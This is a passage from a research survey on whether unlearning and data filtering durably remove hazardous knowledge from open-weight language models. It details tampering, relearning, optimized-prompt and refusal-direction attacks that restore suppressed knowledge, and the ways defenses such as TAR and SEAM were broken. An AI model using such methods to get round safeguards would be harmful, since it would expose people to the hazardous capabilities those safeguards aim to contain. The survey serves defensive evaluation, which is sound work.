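| Optimized text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Brief fine-tuning | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The last attack returned the RMU model to its original score without changing any weights. The fine-tuning in the table used a few examples from the forget set, but these weren't necessary. Fine-tuning on ten examples that by design contained none of the forgotten material brought the RMU model to 61.6%, and using more examples restored all three models. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does.

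Knowing the unlearning method can also help an attacker optimize text to get around it. When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, their automated search for jailbreaks failed against it. Łucki and colleagues succeeded with a similar search adapted to the way RMU disrupts a model's activations. An attacker who didn't know about RMU might have given up after the first search failed.

NPO resisted the attacks better, although it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six percentage points. After the attacks in the table, the NPO model scored between 45% and 47%. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so these attacks may have recovered little biology knowledge. But training on the ten examples that contained no forgotten material raised the model's score to 52.7%, and training on the larger number of examples restored it fully.

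Hu and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who has neither the original model nor the full forget set. In one experiment, they trained a model on material about Harry Potter and then made it forget that material. The attacker had excerpts from the books that never mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After the attacker trained it on the excerpts, it answered "Hermione Granger" again. This kind of attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning.

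The attacker did not always need excerpts. Hu and colleagues also had a model memorize passages from one of the Harry Potter novels, and scored how closely its completions matched the real text, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before NPO and 0.03 after. Training on general facts about the main characters then raised it to 0.72. Those facts included no text from the passages, so the wording must still have been in the weights.

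In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods against five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model. They used 65 models derived from Llama 3 8B, saved at several stages of unlearning. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions. Unlearning lowered this to between 24% and 32%, and the best prompt attack raised it no higher than 39%. The best tampering attack raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods.

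All the fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, and for six of the methods a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. The exception, a method that trains a model to resist tampering, limited the score to 36%. But that model's conversation score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and it struggled to write fluently.

Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, it also matched or beat a private set of prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from the rest of the team. A developer who plans to keep a model behind an interface could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might bring out. Che and colleagues acknowledge that models from other families may behave differently.

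### Proud and Fram's tests on harmless subjects

In November 2026 two researchers at the AI company Reflection published a series of tests that use no hazardous material at all. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used geography and film directors as stand-ins for hazardous facts, and programming in Perl as a stand-in for a hazardous skill. They assume an attacker who has the weights, and they require the removal to satisfy

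$$\max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau.$$

Here θ stands for the edited weights, *a* for any attack within a fixed budget, and *f* for any format for asking about the subject. *M* is the model's score, "cast" converts the weights to the number format people will run them in, and τ is the highest acceptable score. The edit must also keep damage to other abilities below a set limit. Because the formula takes the maximum, the removal fails if any combination of attack and format brings out the knowledge. None of the tested methods met all these requirements.

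#### Facts that survive a refusal

For the first geography test, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about certain places, and to give a plausible wrong answer if someone stripped out the refusals. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the refusing models whether each one was right. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untreated Qwen3-8B.

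This is good evidence that the models still knew the facts, but it would not have helped an attacker much. The refusing models got 83.7% of the questions right, counting those for which the small model never suggested the right answer, while the small model's most frequent suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. Also, the training was a kind of refusal training, which does not aim to remove facts from the weights.

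RMU does aim to suppress the knowledge itself, and the same thing happened. In the deepest edits, the models preferred the correct completion of a sentence for only 47% to 60% of the facts. But when asked about each candidate, they were always most likely to answer "yes" to the correct one. All 24 RMU versions also damaged other abilities beyond the limit, so even edits strong enough to do unacceptable harm left the facts recognizable.

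The film experiments used invented facts about who directed which film. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about these facts and added a defense meant to mislead attackers about which direction in the activations controls refusal. Five of the 12 defended models passed the initial checks, and an attack removed nearly all the refusals from all five. Afterwards, the models named the correct director for 0% to 46% of the test films, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defense. But they still ranked the correct director first among four names 94% to 99% of the time.

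The results don't show that the defense caused the lower recall. The researchers measured recall and recognition on different films, and they only accepted attacks that left recognition above 90%. They also designed the attack to remove refusals, so one designed to restore recall might have done better.

#### The collapse of Perl

Proud and Fram wanted to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl while keeping its ability to write Python and Bash. They ran the programs it wrote for 33 Perl problems and checked the results, because a model can keep writing text that looks like a program long after its programs have stopped working.

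RMU was first applied to all 36 layers at once. The model initially solved 93.9% of the problems. Its accuracy declined gradually for several hundred training steps, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between steps 367 and 373. This was a single run, but a different method, which replaces the model's internal representations with noise, produced a sharp fall within one step in all eight of its runs.

A sudden collapse makes it hard for the developer to stop after the unwanted skill has gone but before related skills suffer. The researchers tried to do this in five new all-layer runs, and three damaged Bash skills before Perl skills had fallen far enough. In another five runs, they included Bash in the material the model was supposed to retain, but all five still damaged Bash skills first. The usual warning sign, the probability the model gives to correct solutions, was also unreliable. The same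 kind of fall in probability accompanied a severe loss of working programs under one method and a slight loss under another.

Editing a single layer caused a more gradual decline. All five runs had a checkpoint at which Perl performance had fallen by at least 56% without too much damage elsewhere. Editing more layers produced such a checkpoint in at most two of five runs. These edits also differed in which layers were changed and how strongly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

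The researchers then trained each of the five clean single-layer models on eight Perl examples, and all five regained at least half of the Perl performance they had lost. A model that had fallen from 94% to 41%, for example, would recover to at least 68%. Having so few examples made the test hard for the attacker, but the removal was also mild, since a model could count as clean while still solving about 41% of the problems. A more complete removal might take longer to reverse, but in these experiments it also tended to damage performance in Python or Bash.

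#### Changes that disappear in rounding

Developers usually train a model's weights at high precision and publish them at lower precision to save space. In the common published format, the possible values near 0.0123 are about 0.00006 apart. If training moves a weight from one of these values by less than half that distance, rounding it for publication returns it to the original value. A gentle edit may consist largely of changes this small.

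In two early Perl runs, the effect of unlearning on the probability of correct solutions was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the model during training. A developer who tests only the training version could therefore publish a model that has forgotten much less than the version tested. Rounding can also undo an attacker's changes. For the weakest attack, 82% of the recovered Perl ability disappeared in the less precise format, although the margin of error was wide. Somewhat stronger attacks kept almost all of it, so Proud and Fram warn against treating rounding as a defense.

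The tested models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. A real weapons project also involves far more than recalling a fact or writing a short program. Still, the results give no reason to think that hazardous knowledge would be easier to remove selectively than knowledge of Perl.

### Why small edits come undone

The usual explanation for these results is that unlearning changes too little of the model. Knowledge from pretraining is spread across many weights, and the retain loss discourages large changes to them. The easiest way to lower the forget loss is to interfere with how the model uses the knowledge, which leaves most of the knowledge in place.

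Łucki and colleagues found direct signs of this in their RMU model. When they removed the 0.9% of weights that seemed most responsible for its poor biology score, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. Deleting weights can't add knowledge of biology, so the deleted weights must have been blocking knowledge, or at least an ability to handle the questions, that the rest of the model still had.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines the models that lie between the original and the unlearned one. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θᵤ the unlearned set, a model part of the way along is

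$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u,$$

with *t* between 0 and 1. If forgetting built up evenly, a model halfway along would have forgotten about half as much. Instead, the model can behave much like the original for most of the path and forget sharply near certain points. An unlearned model just past such a point would need only a small push in the right direction to remember again.

The remaining puzzle is why ordinary training pushes in the right direction. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions. These are common to many texts, so training on a related text affects them too, and it often reversed more than 90% of the change.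 In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction *k* is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose the variance in one direction is 100 times that in another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% in the second.

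If the explanation is right, unlearning aimed at the minor directions should last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. After relearning, a model treated with RMU scored 54.6%, and aiming RMU at the minor directions lowered this only to 53.9%. Aiming at the minor directions helped more when combined with an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the training updates. The score was 50.5% with that technique alone and 43.3% with both. The explanation may be right about where the weakness lies, but aiming at the minor directions made little difference by itself.

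### What an attacker loses without the forget set

The Harry Potter experiments show that an attacker can succeed without the exact text, but not how closely a substitute has to resemble it. Hu and colleagues studied this with lists of common first names. They had a model memorize lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", made it forget them, and then trained it on various texts that never included the pair. English lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, lists of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time. Recovery also depended on the strength of the original association. The model could recover the pair completely when it had occurred seven times in each list, but never when it had occurred only once.

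These results suggest that the substitute text should be about the same subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form matters more. They point out that an earlier comparison used more training steps for some texts than for others. When they trained on every text for the same number of steps, closely related texts lost most of their advantage.

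They then made a model forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU and tested whether it could give their full names. They trained some of the unlearned models on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and others on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. Training on the full-name questions consistently restored more of the forgotten names, and in one comparison training on the other questions restored none. Yoon and colleagues found that training on sentences of similar form changes the weights in similar directions. Perhaps unlearning had suppressed the model's tendency to answer full-name questions with a name, and training on any such questions restored it.

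*Beyond Forgetting* reports that fine-tuning on material from one WMDP subject also restored forgotten knowledge of the other, but that fine-tuning on wholly unrelated text did not restore it in the models tested. Fine-tuning therefore does not always undo unlearning. An attacker seems to need text that resembles the forgotten material in subject or form, which is a much weaker requirement than having the forget set.

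Knowing details of the unlearning method may help an attacker more. Hu and colleagues found that relearning worked on an RMU model even when the attacker did not know which layer the developer had altered, but it worked much better when the attacker did know. A model of this size has only a few dozen layers, so keeping the layer secret might delay an attacker but probably wouldn't stop one.

### Recovery or new learning

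Some apparent recovery could be new learning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned a model on some of the questions. The model was older than TOFU, so it could not have known anything about these authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly, even though learning about one invented author should not help with another. The questions must have contained patterns that helped the model guess. With an unlearned model, a researcher might have counted the same improvement as recovered knowledge.

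Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to the optimized text that Łucki and colleagues placed before their questions. It was 100 tokens long, with about 32,000 possibilities for each token, so it could carry about

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$$

bits of information. Choosing one of four answers takes two bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would take 1,430. In principle the text could have contained the answers. But Łucki and colleagues optimized it on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, so it is hard to see how it could have supplied hundreds of others. It might have helped the model cope with the multiple-choice format instead.

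Further results support the possibility that a restored test score overstates the help an attacker would get. With such text in front of the questions, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Hu and colleagues restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences. Łucki and colleagues noticed that some of their attacked models scored well on the test but remained useless in conversation.

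The best way to separate recovery from new learning is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Let *U* be the accuracy of the unlearned model and *N* that of the model that never had the knowledge, and let *U*′ and *N*′ be their accuracies after the training. The part of the improvement that comes from surviving knowledge is then

$$(U' - U) - (N' - N).$$

Suppose a model made to forget some novels improves from 30% to 60% on questions about them after further training. If a model that was never trained on the novels improves from 30% to 35% with the same further training, surviving knowledge explains 25 of the first model's 30 points. If the second model instead improves to 55%, surviving knowledge explains only five.

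Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested unlearning with independent facts, such as the years in which historical events took place. They made a model forget all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For facts learned in pretraining, the model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. To check the design, they also trained a model on four fifths of a list of randomly generated birthdays it had never seen. It scored 31.2% on the remaining birthdays, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

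The birthday results also support the doubt about benchmarks such as TOFU, in which models learn the facts by fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, far lower than for facts learned in pretraining.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and another with the same architecture on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. Judged by its behavior, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean nearly perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and also imitated the English-only one, learned Korean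 about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

One of Proud and Fram's experiments had the opposite result. They removed facts from a very small model by resetting the embeddings of 140 names, which lowered its recall of those facts to 6%. Copying in the embeddings from a separately trained model raised recall to 82%. But the copied embeddings also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained without material about those names, so much of the apparent recovery may have come from information in the other model.

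Proud and Fram had no model trained without Perl to compare against, so they can't say how much of the recovery in that test was new learning. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language from scratch, although the model's knowledge of Python could have helped. For hazardous biology, researchers could use O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as the comparison.

A second control should check that the unlearned model can still learn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a Llama model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points after modest relearning. Some other unlearned versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. To rule out such damage in one edited model, Proud and Fram taught it invented facts. It learned five out of eight, compared with six for the unedited model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports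 that permanent forgetting without harm to other abilities is exceptionally difficult to achieve, and identifies one case that appears to qualify.

The developer, unlike the attacker, has reason to care whether an attack uncovers knowledge that survived unlearning or teaches it to the model again, because the difference shows how much better unlearning could help. Better unlearning could make an attack harder if the attack works mainly by uncovering surviving knowledge. But even perfect unlearning would not stop an attack that works just as well on a model that never had the knowledge.

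## Whether protection can hold when the design is known

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a safeguard for an open-weight model has to work against attackers who know the model's architecture and the safeguarding method. Developers should therefore ask how much effort these attackers would still need to recover the hazardous knowledge. Ordinary unlearning does badly by this standard because brief fine-tuning usually reverses it. The two main alternatives are to keep the knowledge out of the training data or to train the finished model to resist further training.

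*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares evaluating safeguards to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A useful claim about a language model's safeguards would likewise assume an expert attacker and specify the tools and time available.

### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal version of this test. Let θ be the released weights and *A* an attack, meaning a complete plan for training the model further. Let θₜ be the weights after *t* training steps, and let *L* be the loss on the task the attacker wants the model to perform. The recovery time is the first step at which the expected loss is no higher than a chosen threshold ε:

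$$\tau(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. An attacker can choose among many attacks, so the recovery time for a whole class of attacks is that of the fastest one:

$$\tau_{\text{class}}(\theta) = \min_{A \,\in\, \text{class}} \tau(\theta; A).$$

Suppose a developer makes a model forget the rules of bridge, and three ways of retraining it restore them in 900, 400 and 30 steps. The recovery time is 30 steps rather than the average of 443, because an attacker who understands the safeguard will look for the fastest way around it.

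The definition counts only the training steps needed to recover the knowledge. It assumes the attacker already has the training data, although collecting that data may take more effort than the training.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms associated with dual-use biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage they ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

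The table shows results on the WMDP biology questions, using the researchers' two stricter versions of the test. Guessing would score 25% on either version. General ability is the average score on four unrelated or mostly unrelated tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | Each answer rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
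| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the answers, and filtering reduced their general ability little or not at all. They might have scored lower than the unfiltered model because the filter had removed multiple-choice biology questions from the training data. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the gap between them remained.

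The researchers then trained the models on text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and the filtered models have little to uncover.

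Filtering also still works well when its design is public. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed. Someone who reads the code learns which subject is missing, but not the missing facts.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think suitable training text may be the real obstacle, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That total includes questions written by experts, so the text alone would presumably cost less. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting such text affects how much a model learns from it.

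A model whose training data was filtered can still use the missing information if a user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defenses withstood an attacker who supplied the passage and also fine-tuned the model. People who run their own copy of a model can connect it to a search engine, so filtering offers the most protection when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

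Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out. They found that these models were not consistently harder to tamper with than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model needs no specialized knowledge to be offensive.

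### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Several large developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without cyberattack material is more informative.

On the company's hacking test, which involves exploiting real software flaws, the released model scored 81% and the unrestricted version 90.5%, so the released model failed twice as often (19% of tasks instead of 9.5%). But Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3%, so the released model kept about five sixths of the unrestricted version's improvement over Kimi K3.

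This effect is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, probably for two reasons. If the new model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its post-training, as Maier reports, Moonshot cut the material from later training and left what the base model had already learned. Hacking also depends on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Constantin reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A developer can remove documents about a virus without making a model worse at history, but the skill of finding a flaw in a program is much harder to separate from the skill of repairing one.

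Constantin reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, which is a more modest aim than removing the hacking skill. DeepSeek reports that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. The unrestricted Kimi model would have beaten that score, but the released one does not, so Moonshot achieved its aim for people who use the model as released.

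The 81% figure does not measure what an attacker could achieve by training the model further. Moonshot announced the cuts when it introduced the model, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, so attackers know which skill to try to restore. To judge the protection, one would need to know how much training it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%.

### Training a model to resist tampering

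A developer who has already trained a model can't filter its training data without retraining it from scratch. Tamper-resistant training instead modifies the finished model so that later attempts to restore hazardous knowledge fail or take longer. Progress has been slow, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

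Some newer results look better. Aiming unlearning at the minor directions in a model's activations barely helped RMU by itself, but Xiao and colleagues got much better results by combining it with two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the model's MLPs on forget-set text away from their original directions. CIR is the filter on training updates that they also combined with RMU.

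The researchers retrained each unlearned Llama 3.1 8B model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, before and after relearning | Biology, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| With minor directions | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% |
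| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| With both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

With all three techniques, the biology score after relearning was close to guessing, while the model's MMLU score was 0.6 percentage points below the original. This result is far better than RMU's, although most of the improvement came from CIR.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions the method avoids. On the cybersecurity questions, the score after relearning was 31.6% when the method avoided the dominant directions and 37.6% when it avoided the same number of random ones, which supports their explanation of why relearning works. But the method can be sensitive to its settings. When it avoided only two directions on the biology questions, the score after relearning was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone.

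Their experiments focused on relearning, and they left other attacks, such as jailbreaks, to future work. The scores measure what particular attackers recovered, so they are a lower limit on what the best attacker could recover.

### How changed tests break defenses

Qi and colleagues re-examined two earlier defenses that had also looked strong in their developers' tests. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful requests toward random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. TAR first unlearns the hazardous knowledge, then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. Its developers reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

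An attacker could have beaten TAR by repeating the same attack a few times with the training examples in a different order. The original tests always used the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. For all three attacks on TAR that they repeated this way, the best run scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, close to the original Llama 3 model's score. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had scored about 45%.

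Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when the researchers used a standard training program instead of the developers' own. An earlier version of TAR scored about as well as guessing when the questions were in the usual format, but above 45% when they were formatted as a chat. A later version fixed this weakness but became overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

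TAR also shows how understanding a defense can help an attacker, because its protection depended on attackers not knowing why their training failed. Qi and colleagues found that TAR made the first few steps of some attacks unstable, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. They used this finding to design an attack that stayed stable, and it consistently recovered most of the lost score.

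Qi and colleagues also criticize TAR's developers for summarizing their results as an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 were variations of fine-tuning on the same data. If 27 attacks leave a model at 25% and one raises it to 65%, the average is 26.4%. That looks like almost complete protection, but a real attacker would use the attack that works. Rosati and colleagues' definition avoids this mistake by taking the fastest attack.

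Some defenses fail because they assume the attacker will train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested refusal-trained models with two such defenses, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Simple attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defense and the set of requests.

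TAR resisted the attacks better than SEAM but lowered the Llama model's MMLU score much more. The score was 68.0% without either defense, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Kuo and colleagues then developed a defense against one of the new attacks by simulating it during training. On a small Gemma model, this lowered the attack's success from 93% to 49%, which is a real improvement but leaves the model far from secure.

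These experiments tested refusals, so they don't directly show how well knowledge removal works, but they do show why it would be worth having. When a model refuses to discuss something it knows, an attacker can still try to extract that knowledge, and blocking one method leaves others open. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection probably requires eliminating the knowledge itself.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

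Rosati and colleagues argue that even completely removing hazardous knowledge would not guarantee protection. They measure what a model contains by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the mutual information between a model's output and the correct answer is zero, nobody can use the output to do better than guessing. But this measure describes the model as released, while an attacker cares about how quickly the model changes during training.

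Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the correct answer is the same number. The model's prediction is *ax*. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0, it always predicts 0, so its output contains no information about the answer. Because *x*² is always 1, the loss is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ax - x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2.$$

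At *a* = 0 the loss is 0.5 and its slope is −1. Training moves the weight against the slope, so one step of size 1 gives

$$a = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1,$$

and the loss is now zero. The model has gone from knowing nothing to being perfect in one step. With a step size of 0.1, the weight would go from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and it would take 19 steps to bring the loss below 0.01. A developer who tested only the smaller step size would report a recovery time of 19, although the true value for an attacker free to choose is 1.

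A second version has two weights and predicts *abx*. Releasing it with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, or with both weights at 0, gives the same useless output. From (0, 1), one step of size 1 reaches (1, 1) and perfect predictions. From (0, 0), the slope is zero in both directions, so ordinary training never moves the weights and the recovery time is infinite, even though the information is the same in both cases. But an attacker who first set *b* to 1 by hand would then need just one step.

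Recovery time can also change while the amount of information stays the same. Suppose a one-weight model trains on five examples with a step size of 0.5. Four have the answer 0, and the other has an answer *Y* that is either 1 or −1. If that example comes last, the final weight is 0.5*Y*. If it comes first, later training shrinks the weight to about 0.03*Y*. An attacker can read *Y* from the weight's sign in both cases, so the two weights contain the same information about *Y*. But if the attacker then trains on that example with a step size of 0.1, bringing the loss below 0.01 takes 12 steps when the example originally came last and 19 when it came first.

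The tasks in these examples are much easier than relearning virology. In the first, the input already contains the answer, and the model only has to start using it. The examples prove that a lack of information can't guarantee slow recovery for every possible model, but they don't show that a real filtered model will recover quickly.

#### Equivalent forms of the same model

Rosati and colleagues therefore also tested real models. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, for example when a network's internal numbers are reordered. Some of these equivalent forms respond differently to the same training, and converting a model from one form to another takes very little computation. In a test on a small language model that had unlearned two categories of news article, an equivalent form relearned them in 25 training steps instead of 280. This comparison was run only once.

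They then trained the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on most of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on 100 others. They compared the released form of each model with a slower form of the unfiltered model and a faster form of the filtered one. The table shows the median number of steps before a model first got 60% of its training questions right, and its average accuracy after 293 steps.

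| Model | Steps to 60% | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster form | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model in its faster form learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model in its slower form took longer than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed knowledge from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering after accounting for the model's form.

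The results don't fully support that conclusion. On new questions, the faster form cut the unfiltered model's lead from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0. The remaining gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each condition and 100 test questions. The original difference in speed is also uncertain, because it was 25 steps and the researchers measured accuracy only every 25 steps.

The comparison also leaves out a faster form of the unfiltered model. An attacker would use the fastest form available, so under Rosati and colleagues' definition, a fair test would compare the fastest known form of each model. Slowing down the unfiltered model shows that a difference in recovery speed doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. But the slowdown wouldn't protect the model from an attacker who knew how to convert it back.

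The results are also harder to interpret because the experiment used the full set of WMDP biology questions, on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model's 45.3% on new questions could therefore reflect patterns in the test more than knowledge of biology.

The training also differed from O'Brien and colleagues', lasting 293 steps instead of up to 10,000 and using multiple-choice questions with their answers instead of long scientific texts. The results show that resistance measured on one form of a model may not carry over to another, but they can't show how the filtered models would compare over a much longer attack.

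Rosati and colleagues say that their argument limits what information removal can guarantee by itself, and that filtering and unlearning may still be useful. Filtering may also create work for an attacker that their definition leaves out. Changing the form of a model can make it learn faster, but it can't supply facts that were never in the training data, so an attacker still has to find those facts and put them into the new training material or the prompt.

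## Threat models for different kinds of release

An unlearned model may be safe enough to host behind an interface but not to publish, because an attacker can do much more with a downloaded copy. The table compares five kinds of release, on the assumption that the developer keeps the training data private and hosted services return only text.

| Release | What the attacker probably knows | What the attacker can do | Label | Most that unlearning can achieve |
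|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind an interface | The model's name, and which subjects it handles badly | Send prompts | Black-box | Keep the knowledge out of the model's answers |
| Unlearned version of an open model, behind an interface | The architecture, the family and perhaps the unlearning method | Send prompts, and study the original or a related model privately | Gray-box | Keep the knowledge out of this service's answers |
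| Hosted model that customers may fine-tune | The model's name and sometimes its family | Send prompts, and change the weights without seeing them | Gray-box, with permission to modify | Keep the knowledge out of the answers, if the provider repeats the unlearning after customers' training |
| Open unlearned weights, original never released | The architecture, the family and every weight | Anything, on a private copy | White-box | Make recovery about as expensive as teaching the subject to a model that never learned it |
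| Open unlearned weights, original public | The same, plus every weight of the original | Anything, including using the original instead | White-box | Stop products built on the unlearned version from revealing the knowledge in normal use |

Attackers have white-box access in both open releases, but unlearning can keep knowledge from them only if they can't download the original model. The "white-box" label alone therefore doesn't show how much unlearning can achieve.

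A closed model's weights can also leak or be stolen. Someone who steals an unlearned model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open model. Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests for models whose weights might leak, as well as for open models and those that customers can fine-tune.

The survey's gray-box attacker is most realistic when a company hosts an unlearned version of an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They can practice where the provider can't see their failed attempts. But if the original model is public and contains just as much hazardous knowledge, it would be easier to get that knowledge from the original. The gray-box attack matters more when the company has trained its version well beyond the public one, or never released the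 version it started from.

### Hosted models that customers can fine-tune

A provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change a model's weights but keeps the weights on its own computers. The provider can therefore repair the unlearning after a customer's training weakens it. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this that takes little compute in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*.

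Their method, K-FADE, calculates a change to the weights that makes forget-set text less probable while disturbing other answers as little as possible. In simplified form, each step is

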